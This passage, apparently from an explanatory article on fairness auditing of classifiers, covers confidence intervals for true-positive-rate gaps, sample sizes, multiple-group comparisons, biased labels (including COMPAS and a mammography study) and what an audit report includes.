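The first row is close to what 400 random labels give in the invented audit. Even an estimate of exactly zero would not be enough to show that the gap is below 5 points, because that requires a standard error of about 3 points or less. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the gap is within the tolerance would be only 38%. The last row passes although the gap is significantly different from zero, which is reasonable if 3 points is tolerable.

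If both groups have a TPR of 90%, an audit needs about 9,600 random labels for an 80% chance of passing. Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula would give about 7,000, but it considers only one end of the band, and when the true gap is zero the interval can extend past either end. Splitting the labels equally between the groups lowers the total to about 6,200, but group B doesn't have the roughly 3,100 cases this would require. An audit of this size is therefore very unlikely to reach "shown to be fair" within 5 points for the TPR, unless good predictors reduce the variance a lot.

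Proving a violation is a separate task. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, compute a lower confidence bound for the gap in a direction chosen beforehand:

- If the bound is above the tolerance, the data certify a violation.
- If it is above zero but within the tolerance, there is a gap, but the data don't show that it is too large.
- If it is zero, the data don't certify any gap in that direction.

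With 400 random labels, the bound lies almost 18 points below the estimate, so the estimated gap must be at least about 23 points to certify a violation of a 5-point tolerance. When the true gap is 10 points, about 12% of draws produce an estimate that large. For early warnings, Tang and colleagues offer tests that are more sensitive but risk more false alarms when the gap is close to the tolerance.

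Readers should check what "certified" means in an audit. Tang and colleagues certify violations, whereas *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes certifying fair subpopulations. If the audit tests the hypothesis that the gap is zero, a 5% error rate limits how often it wrongly reports a violation, but not how often it wrongly certifies a subpopulation as fair.

### The largest of many gaps

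An auditor who compares many groups and reports the largest gap will find one even if the classifier treats everyone alike. Suppose every group has a TPR of 80% and 16 labeled positives. The average difference between the highest and lowest estimates is then roughly:

| Number of groups | Average largest gap, with no true gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 points |
| 5 | 23 points |
| 10 | 31 points |
| 20 | 37 points |

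Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that six common summaries of group differences, including the largest gap and the variance between groups, are all biased upward. A company could wrongly conclude that its classifier is less fair by language than by age just because there are more languages than age bands.

The variance is the easiest summary to correct, because its expected value is

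true variance between groups + average squared standard error.

Lum and colleagues subtract the second term. Resampling the data to get an interval brings the bias back, however, since each resample adds another layer of sampling noise, and the auditor has to subtract that as well. They tested 95% intervals on 100 artificial groups with an average of 50 people each. The intervals contained the true variance this often:

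| Artificial groups | No correction | One correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15% | 68% | 95% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10% | 60% | 93% |

On the census income data, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in TPR by race and by age. With both corrections, the intervals included zero.

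The correction removes false alarms but doesn't help find real gaps. In the invented audit, estimates of 90% and 80% have a variance of 50 squared points, and their average squared standard error is 57. The corrected variance would be negative, so the auditor would set it to zero, although the true gap is 10 points.

To say which groups are affected, the auditor needs intervals that are all correct at once. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct them by resampling:

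1. Draw the labeled cases with replacement and recompute every group's difference from a benchmark, such as the overall average.
2. Divide each group's change from its original estimate by a scale that allows small groups a wider margin, and record the largest result.
3. Repeat many times and find the value that the largest result stays below in 95% of the draws.
4. Multiply that value by each group's scale to get the group's margin.

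This accounts for overlapping groups, such as women and women under 25, so the margins are narrower than if every comparison were treated as separate, but still wider than ordinary ones. For ten separate groups with standard errors of 10 points, joint 95% intervals extend about 28 points to each side instead of 20. Joint intervals also need a fair amount of data to be reliable. In one simulation, joint 90% bounds held only 84% to 85% of the time with 400 labels, and 88% with 1,600.

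Cherian and Candès use a looser standard when the goal is to list groups that may need help, because wrongly listing a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one. This standard limits the expected share of wrong entries in the list. They set the limit at 10% for COMPAS, the commercial risk score behind the Florida rearrest data. Their list of groups whose FPR was more than 5 percentage points above average included nearly every group of defendants under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

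These joint bounds use only labeled cases. Gao and Gronsbell describe methods that add unlabeled data for many groups as ongoing work.

### When the labels are wrong in one group

Every check so far assumes that the labels are correct. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) states that an audit is only as reliable as its labels. Label errors distort the TPR even when they are spread evenly over both groups, but when they are concentrated in one group, they can hide a gap or create a false one.

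The labels used in an audit can be wrong in the same way as the classifier. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a healthcare system that predicted patients' costs instead of their need for care. An auditor who also used cost as the label would have counted many sick Black patients as healthy, so the system's failure to select them would have looked correct.

The same thing can happen in the invented audit. Suppose that half of the 80 positives that the classifier misses in group B are wrongly labeled negative, perhaps because these patients rarely see a doctor. With all 10,000 labels, the auditor finds 320 flagged and 40 missed positives in group B. The TPR appears to be 89% instead of 80%, and the measured gap almost disappears.

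Unlabeled data can't repair this, because the imputation model is trained on the same wrong labels. Using it can make matters worse by narrowing the interval. With 240 labels from group B, a labels-only interval centered on 89% runs from just under 80% to 98%, so it barely includes the true value. If imputation halves the variance, the interval runs from 82% to 96% and excludes the true value.

An auditor who suspects such errors can at least bound their effect. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive bounds for labels that miss some positives but never invent any. If k of group B's positives carry a negative label, the true TPR lies between

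320 / (360 + k) and (320 + k) / (360 + k).

The lower value applies if the classifier flagged none of the hidden positives, and the upper one if it flagged them all. With k = 40, the range is 80% to 90%, so the gap could be from 0 to 10 points. If the classifier flags hidden positives less often than visible ones, which Fogliato and colleagues consider likely in practice, the true TPR is below the observed one.

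One application of the bounds is to COMPAS, where the label is a new arrest but the outcome of interest is a new offense. Suppose white defendants reoffend as often as Black defendants but police arrest fewer of them. Then 12% of the white defendants would have reoffended without being arrested. For most ways of dividing this 12% between high and low scores, the racial gaps in error rates are larger than those calculated from arrests. This contradicts a common reading that the gaps only reflect different rates of reoffending.

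Biased labels also do harm before the audit starts, because developers use labels to train classifiers and choose thresholds. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a classifier to recognize dense breast tissue in mammograms. In each experiment, they took the images from one scanner manufacturer and changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories. They then chose a threshold that gave an overall FPR of 10% on separate validation images, with either correct or biased labels. The TPRs below, for images from the affected manufacturer, come from a test set with correct labels:

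| Manufacturer with wrong labels | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and threshold choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 89% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| GE | 8% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Fujifilm | 3% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |

For Hologic images, most of the damage came from the threshold. The biased labels made correctly flagged images look like false positives, so the threshold had to be much higher to reach an apparent FPR of 10%. At that threshold, the true FPR for Hologic images was only 1.2%. An auditor with the same biased labels would have measured an overall FPR near the intended 10% and seen nothing unusual. For the two smaller groups, most of the damage came from training, and setting the threshold with correct labels undid little of it. The label errors were artificial and the groups were scanners, not people,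 so the size of the effect may differ in a real audit.

Finding such errors requires more accurate labels for at least some cases, such as those from a second reading by specialists or a measure of illness that doesn't depend on spending. The relabeled cases should include unflagged cases with negative labels from every group. In the example with 40 hidden positives, the hidden positives make up 2.6% of group B's 1,560 unflagged cases with negative labels. Relabeling a random sample of 80 of those cases would find about two hidden positives on average, and none in one sample out of eight.

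### What to report

Huang and Hooker advise fixing all design choices before looking at the data, including the measure, the tolerance and the sample size, and recording which version of the model produced each output. A reader can then see whether the auditor chose the tolerance or the method to suit the result. For the invented audit, a full report could contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
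|---|---|
| Label source | 400 of 10,000 cases drawn at random; two radiologists who did not see the scores labeled all of them |
| Assumption | Random labeling within each group, and equally accurate labels in both |
| Estimator | Infairness, fitted separately in each group, with the flag as the only predictor |
| Labels-only result | TPR 90% in group A and 80% in group B; gap 10 points, 95% interval −11 to +31 |
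| Result with unlabeled cases | Gap 10 points, 95% interval −9 to +29 |
| Tolerance and verdict | 5 points, set in advance; insufficient information |
| Check of missed positives | 3 among group B's 64 labeled unflagged cases, as the imputation predicted |
| Check of coverage | Simulated for 16 labeled positives; the report states how often the interval contained the true value |
| Sensitivity | 24 fewer missed positives in group B would bring the gap down to 5 points; 27 more would raise it to 15 |
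| Label errors | If 40 more of group B's positives carry a negative label, its TPR is between 73% and 82% |

The auditor should report the labels-only result even when its interval is wider, because it shows how much of the conclusion depends on the imputation. The auditor should also report how many groups and measures they examined, including those without a notable gap, and how many of the selected cases never got a label.

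The summary should be no stronger than the verdict. Here it could read: "In our sample, the classifier found a smaller share of the sick patients in group B than in group A, but 400 labels are too few to tell whether the difference is real or whether it is larger than 5 points."
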